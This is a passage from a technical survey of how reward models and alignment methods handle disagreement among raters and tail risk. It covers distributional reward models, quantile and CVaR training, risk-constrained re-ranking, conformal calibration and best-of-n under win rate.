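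A common objection to ranking by a low quantile is that it gives a minority a veto. Under the 10th percentile, any group of at least 10% can block an output. If B's ratings changed so that 90% of people gave it 10 and 10% gave it 5, the 10th percentile would still favour A, by 6 to 5, even though most people would rate B four points above A and the rest only one point below. CVaR at the 20% level, which is the mean of the worst fifth of ratings, would choose B by 7.5 to 6. The veto is therefore a problem mainly for a single low quantile, which ignores how much anyone gains or loses. A veto may still be right when a low rating reflects real harm, such as dangerous medical advice, and wrong when it comes from careless or hostile raters.

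### What pairwise fitting averages

Most reward models learn from comparisons, so it matters what those comparisons say about spread. As the first section noted, Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the Bradley-Terry loss ranks outputs by Borda count when raters differ for reasons the model can't see. The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, its derivative with respect to every score is zero. If the data cover all pairs equally often, this means that for each output y

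Σ σ( s(y) − s(y′) ) = Σ P(y preferred to y′), with both sums over the other outputs y′.

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for y, and the right side is the average number y actually gets. Predicted wins rise with the score, so an output with more actual wins must have a higher score. A small penalty on large scores keeps the result true when some output wins every comparison.

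The paper gives an example with three outputs, here called D, E and F.

| Output | Rewards | Mean reward | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for 40% | 6.0 | 60% |
| E | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 65% |
| F | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 25% |

D has the highest mean by far, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. But E gets the highest Bradley-Terry score, because it beats F in 90% of comparisons while D beats F in only 60%. Without F in the data, D would come first. The winner can therefore depend on which weaker outputs the developer included.

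Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count replaces the reward each person gives an output with that person's ranking of it among all the outputs, then averages the ranks. The size of a reward matters only if it changes the rank. If the dissatisfied fifth gave B 5.9 instead of −5, no vote between A and B would change.

Pairwise fitting therefore doesn't consistently favor either steady or divisive outputs. It picks the steadier output among D, E and F, but the divisive one between A and B. It also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, a known weakness of the Borda count in elections. If the 60% who like D best falsely claimed to prefer F to E, E's average would fall to 35% and D would come first.

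### Learning a distribution from comparisons

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023, still learns from comparisons between outputs but gives each output a distribution of rewards instead of a single reward. The model predicts that one output beats another with the probability that a random draw from the first output's distribution exceeds a random draw from the second's. Training maximises the probability of the observed comparison results, as in Bradley-Terry training.

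In the mean-and-variance form, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each output and treats the rewards as normally distributed. The predicted chance of y beating y′ is

Φ( (μ − μ′) / √(σ² + σ′²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The categorical form instead predicts a probability for each of ten evenly spaced reward values. It adds up the probabilities of all the combinations in which y has the higher value, counting ties as half. This form can represent two separate peaks, as in B's ratings, which a normal distribution can't.

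Votes on a single pair of outputs reveal little about either one's spread. Under a normal model, B's 80% of the votes implies only that its mean reward exceeds A's by 0.84 times √(σ_A² + σ_B²). If all the spread belongs to B, a cautious rule with λ above 0.84 chooses A, but if it all belongs to A, the rule chooses B however large λ is. Comparisons with other outputs help show where the spread lies, since an output with little spread should beat poor ones almost every time. But B's true lead is only 0.17 of its standard deviation, so fitting this model to the votes would make B look much safer than it is.

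The more general objection is that preferences don't fix the scale on which a distributional criterion depends. Comparisons don't measure how much rewards differ, so Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the mean rewards from them, even with unlimited data.

Low quantiles have the same problem. Suppose two equal groups compare outputs G and H, and the first group prefers G while the second prefers H. These votes are consistent with rewards of 5 for G and 4 for H in the first group and 0 and 1 in the second, which make the worst reward higher for H. They are also consistent with rewards of 1 and 0 in the first group and 4 and 5 in the second, which make it higher for G. Distributional preference learning assumes a shape for the reward distribution and treats the two outputs' rewards as independent draws, so its estimates of low quantiles depend partly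 on assumptions that can't be tested with the votes. Ratings on a shared scale avoid this problem if a 2 means roughly the same to everyone.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on comparisons labeled under two instructions, some favoring helpfulness and others harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data under the opposite instruction so that the prompt wouldn't reveal which one applied. The fitted models reflected the conflict between the instructions. In the mean-and-variance form, differences between outputs explained 53% of the variance in reward on the mixed data, compared with 89% and 77% on the two separate datasets.

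The distributional reward models ranked harmful and safe replies to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving harmful help. Ranking by the 1% quantile instead of the mean improved both forms of the model, and it more than halved the categorical form's preference for harmful replies. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons barely changed. The improvement over a standard reward model was smaller, because the distributional models did worse than the standard one when they ranked by the mean. The researchers also built a conflict into the test data, and they ranked existing replies without training a language model on the scores.

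A very low quantile can also favour bland outputs. For a normal distribution, the 1% quantile is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. In the burn example from the first section, the short standard advice had a mean rating of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.45, so this formula gives it 1.96. "See a doctor", which everyone rated 2, scores 2.0 and is chosen. Yet nobody rated the standard advice below 2, and nine people in ten rated it higher than 2. The true 1% quantile of both answers is 2, and CVaR prefers the standard advice at every level above 10%. The error comes from the normal approximation, under which the spread among ratings of 2, 3 and 4 implies some ratings below 2. A developer who subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean can make the same mistake without computing a quantile.

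### Learning quantiles from ratings

With ratings, a model can learn quantiles directly. For a level τ between 0 and 1, a rating r and a predicted quantile q, the pinball loss is

τ (r − q) if r ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − r) if r < q.

At τ = 0.1, the loss per point is nine times as large for predicting too high as for predicting too low. Raising the prediction q slightly increases the loss by 1 − τ per point for each rating below q and reduces it by τ per point for each rating above q. These changes cancel when a share τ of the ratings lies below q, which is the definition of the τ-quantile. For output B at τ = 0.1, the average loss is 1.2 for a prediction of −5, 2.4 for the mean of 7, and 2.7 for 10. At τ = 0.5, the best prediction is 10, B's median.

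Nicolai Dorka used this loss to build quantile reward models in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*. The starting point was an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, whose weights stayed fixed. On top of it, Dorka fitted small linear layers for 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, truthfulness and code style, using ratings from eight datasets. Each attribute had 19 layers, one for every quantile from 5% to 95% in steps of 5 points. A separate network then read the prompt and assigned the attributes weights gₘ that add up to 1. The combined quantile at each level was

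Q(τ) = Σ gₘ Qₘ(τ), summed over the attributes m.

Dorka trained the weights on preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss, using the mean of the combined distribution as the score.

The paper calls the result a mixture of the attribute distributions, but it averages their quantiles, which generally gives a different distribution. Suppose everyone rates an answer 10 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the two weights are equal. A mixture would put half the probability on 10 and half on 0. The averaged quantiles are all 5, which hides the conflict between the attributes. Averaging quantiles is correct for a weighted total only if the people who give the lowest ratings on one attribute also give the lowest on the others. The fitted spread also includes whatever the linear layers fail to explain, so it doesn't measure only disagreement among people.

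To make training risk-averse, Dorka replaced the mean with the expected utility

E[ −exp(−λr) ],

averaged over the predicted quantiles. A larger λ makes low rewards count for more. Ranking by this utility is still ranking by a mean, only of a transformed reward. Someone who thinks that a −5 does more damage than the number suggests could relabel the ratings in the same way and keep the expected-value criterion. No fixed relabelling turns a mean into a quantile or CVaR, because there the weight of one rating depends on the output's other ratings.

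On RewardBench in 2024, the quantile model scored 91.2. ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts one number per attribute, scored 90.8, and the original Bradley-Terry model scored 83.6. Both newer models used attribute ratings, so most of the gain over Bradley-Terry probably didn't come from learning a distribution. The quantile model was better than ArmoRM on difficult chat and reasoning but worse on safety (91.1 against 92.2). The quantile model's scores use only the mean of its distribution, so they don't test the risk-averse criterion.

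Dorka tested that criterion by training two language models with reinforcement learning, one on the expected reward and one on the risk-averse utility. The second model had higher reward quantiles from 5% to 25% and about the same mean reward. However, Dorka used the same reward model for training and evaluation, and no people rated the outputs. The experiment showed that a policy can learn to raise the lower tail of predicted rewards with little reduction in their mean, but not that users received fewer bad answers. Dorka also suggested using the distributions to choose among outputs when the model answers. Later work pursued that idea and added human ratings.

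### Choosing by a risk-constrained score

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, re-rank a fixed set of candidates without retraining the language model or the reward model. Their main score is the entropic value,

V = −(1/β) log E[ exp(−βR) ],

where R is an output's reward across raters and β > 0 sets the degree of caution. It gives the same ranking as Dorka's utility but is in reward units. For small β it is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance.

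The score V also has a worst-case interpretation. Suppose an adversary can change the mix of raters but incurs a penalty equal to the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) of the new mix from the real one, divided by β. V is the lowest sum of mean reward and penalty that the adversary can reach. For output B at β = 0.04, the adversary reaches it by raising the share of dissatisfied raters from 20% to 31%. The mean reward falls to 5.3 and the penalty is 0.9, so V is 6.2, which is still higher than A's 6. A ranks higher once β exceeds about 0.049.

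DARC has two stricter versions. DARC-τ limits the risk premium, which is the mean minus V. B's premium at β = 0.04 is 0.8, so a limit of 0.5 would rule it out. DARC-ε first keeps every candidate whose V is within ε of the best, then returns the one with the smallest standard deviation. With ε = 0.25, both A and B pass the first step and the system returns A. This rule directly limits the loss in V but not the loss in mean reward.

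Zou and colleagues also justify subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean because the result is a lower confidence bound on the mean. Since this justification rests on estimation uncertainty, the penalty should shrink as ratings accumulate, while the entropic penalty should not.

The effect of a given β depends on the reward scale. Zou and colleagues point out that adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change the ranking, which suits reward models with no fixed zero. But multiplying all rewards by a constant can change the ranking. On scores between 0 and 1, a β of 1 puts an output's value at most 0.125 below its mean. On the scale of the A/B example, the same β would return A if just one person in 61,000 gave B −5 and everyone else gave it 10. A developer who changes the reward model therefore has to choose β again.

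The main automated tests used β = 1. A language model produced 16 candidates per prompt, and a reward model scored each candidate along with eight rewordings that kept its content. The "risk" of an output was the standard deviation of these nine scores, which measures how sensitive the reward model is to wording, not how much people disagree. With nine scores and β = 1, V is at most 2.2 points above the lowest score. The standard deviations below are often larger than that, so the method often ranked outputs by something close to their lowest score.

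| Language model and test set | Mean reward, best-of-16 | Mean reward, DARC-ε | Risk, best-of-16 | Risk, DARC-ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 4.53 | 4.46 | 6.50 | 5.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 4.52 | 4.38 | 7.46 | 5.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MT-Bench | 4.09 | 3.96 | 3.54 | 2.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 3.29 | 3.18 | 3.11 | 2.36 |

DARC-ε lowered this measure of risk by 16% to 25% and the mean reward by 2% to 3%. The average length of the outputs hardly changed, so there is no sign that the method lowered risk just by favoring short answers. DeAL, a baseline that uses a reward model to steer the language model's output during generation, had the highest mean reward among the methods that need no retraining, but also the highest risk. The extra scoring added at most about 3% to the response time.

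Zou and colleagues checked the rewording measure against disagreement among several human raters of the same output. The rank correlation was 0.65, falling to 0.41 after they controlled for mean reward and length. The measure identified 64 of the 100 prompts with the most human disagreement, compared with 20 expected by chance. It is good enough to find prompts worth checking, but too rough to estimate what share of people an answer would fail. Zou and colleagues also describe it as a screening signal, not a calibrated estimate.

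The more important test used human ratings of answers to MT-Bench questions. Separate groups of people rated the answers for selection and for evaluation. Besides DeAL, the baselines included RBoN, which adds a bonus for outputs that are probable under the language model, and Caution, which penalises unusual outputs.

| Method | Mean human rating | Average standard deviation across raters | Mean rating on the worst 10% of prompts |
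|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
| RBoN | 7.71 | 0.62 | 7.26 |
| Caution | 7.82 | 0.61 | 7.15 |
| DeAL | 7.83 | 0.72 | 7.08 |
| DARC | 7.84 | 0.60 | 7.36 |
| DARC-ε | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |

DARC-ε had the smallest spread and, surprisingly, also the highest mean. If the estimates were exact, ranking by the mean would always give the highest mean, so the gain over best-of-n must come from errors in the estimated means or from chance in the evaluation. An output that ranks first on a few divided ratings may have drawn unusually generous raters, and penalising spread makes it less likely to be chosen. This is a good practical reason to use DARC, but it is a stronger argument for better estimation than for giving up some average quality to protect a minority.

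The size of the gain is also uncertain. The table implies an improvement of 0.52 points over best-of-n, whereas another analysis of human ratings in the same paper gives 0.13 for the same method. The improvement was 0.13 points in the fifth of prompts where people disagreed least about the best-of-n answer, and largest, at 1.04 points, in the fifth where they disagreed most. In that last group, DARC-ε won on 51 prompts, tied on 45 and lost on 4. Part of this pattern could be regression to the mean, if the divisive answers also happened to have unusually low ratings.

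Adding DARC-ε to a language model trained with rDPO, a preference-learning method designed for noisy labels, shows a trade-off more clearly. The mean rating fell from 8.17 to 8.15, and the standard deviation across raters fell from 0.69 to 0.58. But the largest average spread in the table is only 0.72 on a ten-point scale, compared with 6 for output B. MT-Bench questions seem to produce few answers that delight most people and badly fail the rest, so the test provides little evidence about the cases where a distributional criterion should matter most.

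The last column takes the mean rating for each prompt and averages the lowest tenth of those means. It measures results on the worst prompts, but not how bad a single answer can be for some of its readers.

### Penalising uneven scores across criteria

An output can also be uneven because it does well on one criterion and badly on another. A medical answer may be clear but leave out a vital warning. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, address this during reinforcement learning. Their method builds on GDPO, which samples a group of outputs for each prompt and scores each output on several criteria. GDPO rescales each criterion to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 within the group, then averages the criteria. RVPO replaces the average with a soft minimum,

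−(1/k) ln( (1/M) Σ exp(−k Zⱼ) ),

where Zⱼ is the rescaled score on criterion j and M is the number of criteria. This is DARC's entropic value with criteria in place of raters and k in place of β. As k approaches 0 it becomes the mean, and as k grows it approaches the lowest score.

Suppose one answer scores 1.5 on clarity and −1 on completeness, and another scores 0 on both. The first answer has the higher mean, 0.25 compared with 0. But at k = 2 its soft minimum is −0.66, compared with 0 for the second answer, so training reinforces the second more. Completeness has 99% of the weight in the gradient for the first answer at k = 2, compared with 78% at k = 0.5.

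In the main experiment, Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 20,000 medical prompts, each with 5 to 17 criteria. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer met each criterion. They then tested the models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical questions with their own scoring criteria. They raised k from 0.5 to 2.0 during training and repeated every run with five random seeds. Each cell gives the average HealthBench score at the best checkpoint, followed by the score at the end of training.

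| Training signal | 3B model | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score from the judge | 0.167 / 0.072 | 0.196 / 0.160 | 0.242 / 0.143 |
| Weighted sum of the criteria | 0.179 / 0.064 | 0.213 / 0.035 | 0.232 / 0.039 |
| Mean of rescaled criteria (GDPO) | 0.178 / 0.111 | 0.192 / 0.022 | 0.207 / 0.042 |
| Lowest rescaled criterion | 0.180 / 0.136 | 0.190 / 0.041 | 0.243 / 0.157 |
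| Mean minus variance | 0.172 / 0.023 | 0.215 / 0.160 | 0.222 / 0.153 |
| Soft minimum (RVPO) | 0.180 / 0.154 | 0.214 / 0.152 | 0.254 / 0.217 |

RVPO beat GDPO at every size, most clearly at the end of training, when GDPO's scores had collapsed at 7B and 14B. Its lead over simpler baselines is less certain. At 14B, the baseline that uses a single overall score from the judge came within 0.012 of RVPO at the best checkpoint, less than the variation between seeds. At 7B, that baseline finished slightly ahead of RVPO. The researchers chose k by its performance on HealthBench at 7B, without a separate development set, so the 7B results may slightly overstate RVPO's performance.

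The improvement in the total was uneven across qualities. In single runs with 7B models, RVPO did better than GDPO on accuracy, completeness and awareness of context, but worse on communication and following instructions. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions was broadly similar in single runs. In a tool-calling task, models trained with RVPO learned the required format faster, but their final accuracy was about the same as with other methods.

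A single criterion, like a minority of raters, can gain too much influence when its scores are low, and those scores may be low because the judge is unreliable. Montero and colleagues tested this with a 3B model by randomly flipping half of the judge's answers on one criterion. The criterion's weight rose to 2.1 times an equal share when training used only the lowest score, but to 1.2 times with the soft minimum. HealthBench scores hardly changed. The errors were independent across outputs, so the test doesn't cover a judge with a consistent bias that a language model could learn to exploit.

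Rescaling makes RVPO depend on the score scale in another way. When 15 of 16 outputs meet a criterion, the one that fails gets a rescaled score of −3.9, but when only one meets it, the others each get just −0.26. RVPO therefore penalizes an output most for failing a criterion that the rest of its group meets, and only slightly for failing one that nearly every output misses, however important that criterion is. Rescaling also cancels any weights the developer applied beforehand, so an optional yes-or-no criterion counts as much as an essential one.

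Applying the weights after rescaling fixes this. In a single run with a 7B model, GDPO with such weights ended at 0.213, compared with 0.204 for RVPO without them. RVPO did worse with the weights. One run per setting can't establish which method is better, but a developer who already knows which criteria matter most should try a weighted mean before adding a penalty for unevenness.

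## Criteria that judge all of a policy's outputs together

DARC and RVPO penalise an output whose own scores are uneven. A developer may instead worry that a language model usually answers well but occasionally produces something terrible. In that case the rewards vary from one output to another, so the developer would apply a criterion such as CVaR to the rewards of all the policy's outputs.

This doesn't change which of two outputs is better if the developer knows their true rewards, because a single output's known reward is also its mean, its CVaR and every quantile. It also doesn't change which candidate best-of-n should return. If one system always returns the candidate with the highest true reward and another applies a different rule to the same candidates, the first system's reward is at least as high in every draw. Its mean, every quantile and its CVaR at every level are therefore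 at least as high too.

The choice of criterion matters when a policy can't do its best on every prompt, as in training. Suppose half of all prompts are easy and earn a reward of 8, while the rest are hard and earn 1. If the next stage of training can raise either the easy prompts to 10 or the hard ones to 2, raising the easy prompts gives a higher mean (5.5 against 5), but raising the hard ones gives a higher CVaR at 50% (2 against 1), which is the mean reward over the worst half of outputs.

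### Training on the worst outputs

The training objective is the CVaR of the reward Z that the policy earns. Computing it from the definition means finding a quantile that moves as the policy changes. An equivalent form, which Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced, turns the quantile into one more number to optimise:

CVaR(α) = max over η of { η − (1/α) E[ max(0, η − Z) ] }.

The best η is the α-quantile. Suppose a policy produces three outputs equally often, with rewards of 0, 4 and 10. At α = 50% the best η is 4, the average shortfall below 4 is 4/3, and the CVaR is 4 − 2 × 4/3, or 1.33.

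With η fixed, the expression inside the maximum is the mean of a capped reward. Every output at or above η has the same value, and each point of reward below η lowers the value by 1/α. The cap never gives a worse output a higher value than a better one, but it changes which outputs training reinforces. The table gives each output's value minus the policy's average, which determines whether training makes the output more or less likely.

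| Reward | Training on the mean | Training on CVaR at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.67 | −5.33 |
| 4 | −0.67 | +2.67 |
| 10 | +5.33 | +2.67 |

The cap can also leave training on CVaR alone with no signal to improve. If 60% of outputs get a reward of 4 and 40% get 10, the CVaR at 50% is 4, and it stays at 4 when a little probability moves from the 4s to the 10s.

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, introduce risk aversion gradually so that the policy first learns from successful outputs. They start from a model already fine-tuned on good examples and train it on whole batches. They then shrink the share of each batch used for training at a steady rate, dropping the highest-scoring outputs first, until only the lowest-scoring fraction α remains. They keep the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

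The experiments used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. One task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and two others were to continue possibly toxic text without toxicity. Classifiers scored the continuations. The table gives average scores on the worst prompts; higher scores are better.

| Task | Fine-tuned on good examples | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Risk-averse training |
|---|---|---|---|
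| Film reviews | −2.47 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw comments | 0.53 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.15 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The two toxicity gains are large compared with the variation across three training seeds (standard deviations below 0.08). The standard deviations on film reviews were 0.37 and 0.51, so that gain is less certain. The risk-averse model also became slightly worse at predicting positive reviews, with perplexity rising from 44.3 to 47.4. A single run with the six-billion-parameter GPT-J raised the film-review score from −1.51 to −1.11.

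These scores are means over difficult prompts. They show that training effort moved to those prompts, but they don't measure the worst of many answers to one prompt. Chaudhary and colleagues also report better results over all prompts. If so, average quality didn't fall, ordinary training hadn't found the policy with the highest mean, and part of the benefit came from better optimisation.

The batches pool outputs from many prompts, which affects which outputs fall in the tail. Suppose an easy prompt yields rewards of 8 and 6 equally often, and a hard one yields 2 and 0 equally often. The worst half of the pooled outputs comes entirely from the hard prompt. A CVaR computed separately for each prompt would instead use the 6s from the easy prompt and the 0s from the hard one.

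In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the separate version and train one model that takes the risk level α as an input. A small network predicts the threshold η for each prompt and risk level, and they train it together with the language model using the formula above. Another small network turns α into weights for mixing five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers. This adds about 1% more parameters.

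They trained Pythia-70M, a very small language model, at risk levels of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, then tested it at levels in between. Each comparison model was trained at one fixed level with the earlier risk-averse method. Higher values are better throughout the table.

| Model | Safety, CVaR at 20% | Safety, CVaR at 80% | Film reviews, CVaR at 20% | Film reviews, CVaR at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
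| Trained at 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained at 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Trained at the level tested | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Single adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The single model nearly matched models trained for each risk level. On film reviews, the more cautious model, trained at 10%, did better in the tail but worse on the broader average. This suggests a trade-off, although standard deviations across five seeds were about 0.25. On safety, training at 10% beat training at 90% on both measures, so an adjustable risk level would be of little use there. A separate model judge slightly preferred the safety model trained specifically for the 20% level, choosing it in 56% of comparisons. Liu and colleagues collected no human ratings, which they list as a limitation.

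### Constraints on quantiles and on costly outputs

A developer may prefer to set a target for the bad cases and otherwise maximise the mean. In *Beyond Expectations*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2025) propose quantile-guided alignment, which lets users request an improvement at any quantile of the reward, or at quantiles of several rewards at once. The method enforces these requests by adding terms to the training reward. They report that it significantly improved quality in the targeted tails on conversation and code generation while maintaining overall performance.

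An added term can enforce a requirement that at most 5% of outputs score below 2. The share of outputs below 2 is the mean of a variable that is 1 for those outputs and 0 for the rest, so training can subtract the same penalty from the reward of each output below 2 and raise that penalty until the policy meets the limit. Like any quantile rule, the limit ignores how far below 2 an output scores.

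Other methods score harm separately. Safe RLHF trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximises the mean helpfulness score while limiting the mean harm score. Harmless answers can offset harmful ones under this limit. For example, the mean harm score is zero if 99 answers score −1 and one scores 99.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the limit on mean cost with a comparison of whole cost distributions. Let Q_ref(q) and Q_π(q) be the cost quantiles of the starting model and the new policy. Their method, RAD, requires

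∫₀¹ w(q) · max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q)) dq ≥ κ,

where w sets how much each quantile matters. Equal weights count reductions in cost anywhere, while CVaR weights count them only among the most costly outputs.

The formula counts quantiles that get worse as zero. Suppose the starting model's costs are 0 and 10 with equal chance, and the new policy's are −30 and 20. With equal weights, the left side is 15, which satisfies the constraint for κ = 10 even though the worst outputs have become worse. With CVaR weights on the upper half, the left side would be 0 and the policy would fail. The paper's guarantee of lower tail cost therefore requires that no weighted quantile get worse. According to the paper, such worsening typically approaches zero as training converges.

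Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with several weightings, using three seeds for each. The trained cost model classified 55% of the starting model's answers as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 97% for RAD with CVaR weights. RAD with equal weights reached 92%, so replacing the limit on mean cost didn't help by itself.

| Reduction in cost from the starting model | Safe RLHF | RAD with CVaR weights |
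|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 139 | 127 |
| Tail cost | 83 | 140 |

The units are arbitrary and differ between the rows. (The 83 follows by subtraction from two differences that the paper reports.) RAD lowered the tail much further than Safe RLHF but reduced mean cost less, and its answers tended to score lower on helpfulness. One would expect this trade-off from a tail criterion. It also limits the claim that such criteria do not change rankings. Between two equally helpful outputs, the one with the lower cost is still better, but the constraint affects how much helpfulness is given up in training to avoid a given harm.

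The advantage was less clear on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 29% of prompts and more harmful on 25%, a gap smaller than the variation between seeds. A smoother weighting that rises as a power of q did better, with 30% and 21%, respectively.

### Calibrating a cut-off to human ratings

All these training methods control the tail of a learned score, which may differ from the tail of the ratings people would give. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) leave the language model unchanged and use human ratings to choose a cut-off for a machine's harm score. Higher scores mean more harm here, so CVaR is the average of the highest ratings.

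For each calibration prompt, the language model produces several candidates and people rate how harmful each one is. For every possible cut-off, the method keeps the candidates whose machine scores fall below it and records the worst human rating among them. It then computes the CVaR of these worst ratings across prompts and adds a margin for sampling error to get an upper bound. It chooses the highest cut-off at which this bound meets the target, provided all lower cut-offs meet it too.

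Suppose the target is 0.25. At a cut-off of 0.3 the estimated CVaR is 0.21 with a standard error of 0.01, so the 95% upper bound is about 0.23. At 0.4 the estimate is 0.24 and the bound is 0.26. If these were the only options, the method would choose 0.3.

Because calibration uses the worst accepted candidate, the system may return any candidate below the cut-off. It can also use best-of-n with a helpfulness score to choose among those that pass, as long as it draws no more candidates than in calibration. Drawing outputs until one passes takes the least computation. This requires 2.5 draws on average for a prompt where 40% of outputs pass, but 100 for a prompt where 1% pass. The system can also decline to answer, which the method counts as zero harm, so a system that always refused would meet any target.

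The guarantee holds however poorly the machine score matches human judgement, though a poor score makes the cut-off stricter. The 95% confidence is exact only in the limit of many calibration prompts, and it applies only to new prompts from the same distribution. Chen and colleagues also tried two bounds that are valid for any sample size but give a stricter cut-off.

The experiment used 10,000 prompts with 40 responses each from Llama 2 7B, and 60% of the prompts were for calibration. The "human" ratings came from Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier, and the machine scores came from three versions of it retrained on biased data. The rank correlations between these scores and Detoxify's ratings were 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78. All three bounds kept the CVaR of toxicity within the target on the remaining prompts, and the main method needed the fewest draws. Better-correlated scores reduced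 the number of draws further. The experiment confirms that the calibration works when two scores disagree, but unlike people, a classifier always gives the same text the same rating.

### Win rate and the scale of the reward

The mean and CVaR both depend on the size of reward differences. Suppose policy P yields a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability and policy Q always yields 4.

| | P | Q |
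|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 5 | 4 |
| Mean square root of the reward | 1.58 | 2 |
| Chance of beating the other policy | 50% | 50% |

Taking square roots keeps every output in the same order but reverses the order of the two means. It also reverses the order of CVaR at 90%, where P goes from leading 4.44 to 4 to trailing 1.41 to 2. The win rate stays at 50% because it depends only on which output is better. The order of two policies by a given quantile also stays the same, since an increasing transformation preserves the order of the two quantiles.

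Comparisons between outputs don't measure how much their rewards differ, so a reward model learned from comparisons could order every pair of outputs correctly and still be wrong about which of two policies has the higher mean reward. For this reason, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) judge policies by win rate instead of expected reward in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*.

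A policy's win rate against the base model is the mean percentile of its outputs among the base model's outputs. InfAlign uses this percentile as its calibrated score. A better output never has a lower percentile, so win rate, like CVaR, does not change the ranking of known outputs. For continuous rewards and a perfect score, best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n + 1), or 80% when n = 4. This is because one further draw from the base model is as likely as any of the n candidates to be the best of all n + 1, so it beats them all with probability 1/(n + 1). Gui and colleagues prove that no policy equally close to the base model in Kullback-Leibler divergence can exceed best-of-n's win rate by as much as one percentage point.

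Win rate's independence from scale has a drawback, because a policy that gives a disastrous answer 1% of the time loses at most one percentage point, however bad the answer is. The choice of reference can also change which policy scores higher. Q always beats a reference that always yields 3 and never beats one that always yields 5, while P beats either one half the time. A developer who rejects the mean because its scale is arbitrary therefore has to justify the choice of reference.

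### Best-of-n under win rate

Sriraman and Block analyse best-of-n with an imperfect score and measure regret as a difference in win rate against the base model. They measure the score's error by ε, the chance that the score and the true reward order two random outputs of the base model differently (a tie in only one of them counts half). The reward model that halved every score has an error of zero by this measure. Up to a constant, they prove that

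regret ≤ n · ε · log(1/ε) + E(M), with M = n / log(1/ε).

The first part grows with n because a larger search is more likely to find outputs that the score overrates. The second part measures how hard it is to match a good comparison policy π₀ by drawing from the base model:

E(M) = Σ max(0, π₀(y) − M · π_base(y)), summed over outputs y.

If π₀ returns one output half the time and the base model produces it 1% of the time, that output contributes 0.4 at M = 10 and nothing at M = 50. A larger n shrinks this part, so the best n balances the two.

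They also prove that any method that only samples outputs from the base model and scores them has a worst case nearly this bad, so well-tuned best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Huang and colleagues, using expected true reward and squared error, had earlier found best-of-n suboptimal in general and proposed a variant that penalises outputs improbable under the base model.

Expected reward and win rate disagree because of rare outputs with extreme rewards. Suppose 99% of the base model's outputs have rewards spread between 0 and 1, the other 1% have a reward of 100, and the score ranks that 1% last. A system that returns an ordinary output with a reward near 1 has a mean reward about 99 points lower than one that finds the exceptional outputs, but its win rate is about 99% instead of 99.5%. Such cases make best-of-n look poor on expected reward but hardly affect its win rate.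 They also explain why a small pairwise error gives no general guarantee about mean reward, whereas a small squared error does. When rewards are only 0 or 1, the two criteria agree up to a constant factor.

The result is a worst-case bound, and the paper has no experiments. The bound is also weak at realistic error rates. If ε were 7%, about the error of the best RewardBench models in the first section, the first part would be 0.74 at n = 4 and, at n = 6, above 1, the largest possible regret in win rate. These figures ignore the constant, and the comparison is rough because RewardBench pairs aren't random draws from one model. For win rates against some other model, as in AlpacaEval, the first part is multiplied by the largest ratio between that model's probability for an output and the base model's, which could be very large for long texts.

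Even under win rate, best-of-n can get worse as n grows. Sriraman and Block therefore propose drawing N outputs and returning one at random from the top N/M by score. With N = 100 and M = 10, the system picks from the ten highest-scoring outputs. The bound becomes E(M) + Mε + 1/N, up to a constant, so extra draws no longer increase it. The developer still has to choose M. When the score is accurate, picking at random from the top tenth gives a win rate of about 95%, compared with 99% for ordinary best-of-100.

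## The case for discounting uncertain high scores

Picking at random from the top tenth limits the damage from mistakes at the very top of the ranking, but it treats every output in that tenth alike. A developer who has some idea which scores are unreliable can lower those scores before the system chooses. The argument for this is that the highest of many scores is usually too high, especially where the reward model's errors are large.

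### Why the top score is too high

Suppose n outputs all have a true reward of 0, and each score is the true reward plus an independent error from a standard normal distribution. Each score is right on average, but the highest score equals the largest of the n errors, so its expected value grows with n.

| Candidates | Expected top score | True reward of the output returned |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 |
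| 100 | 2.51 | 0 |
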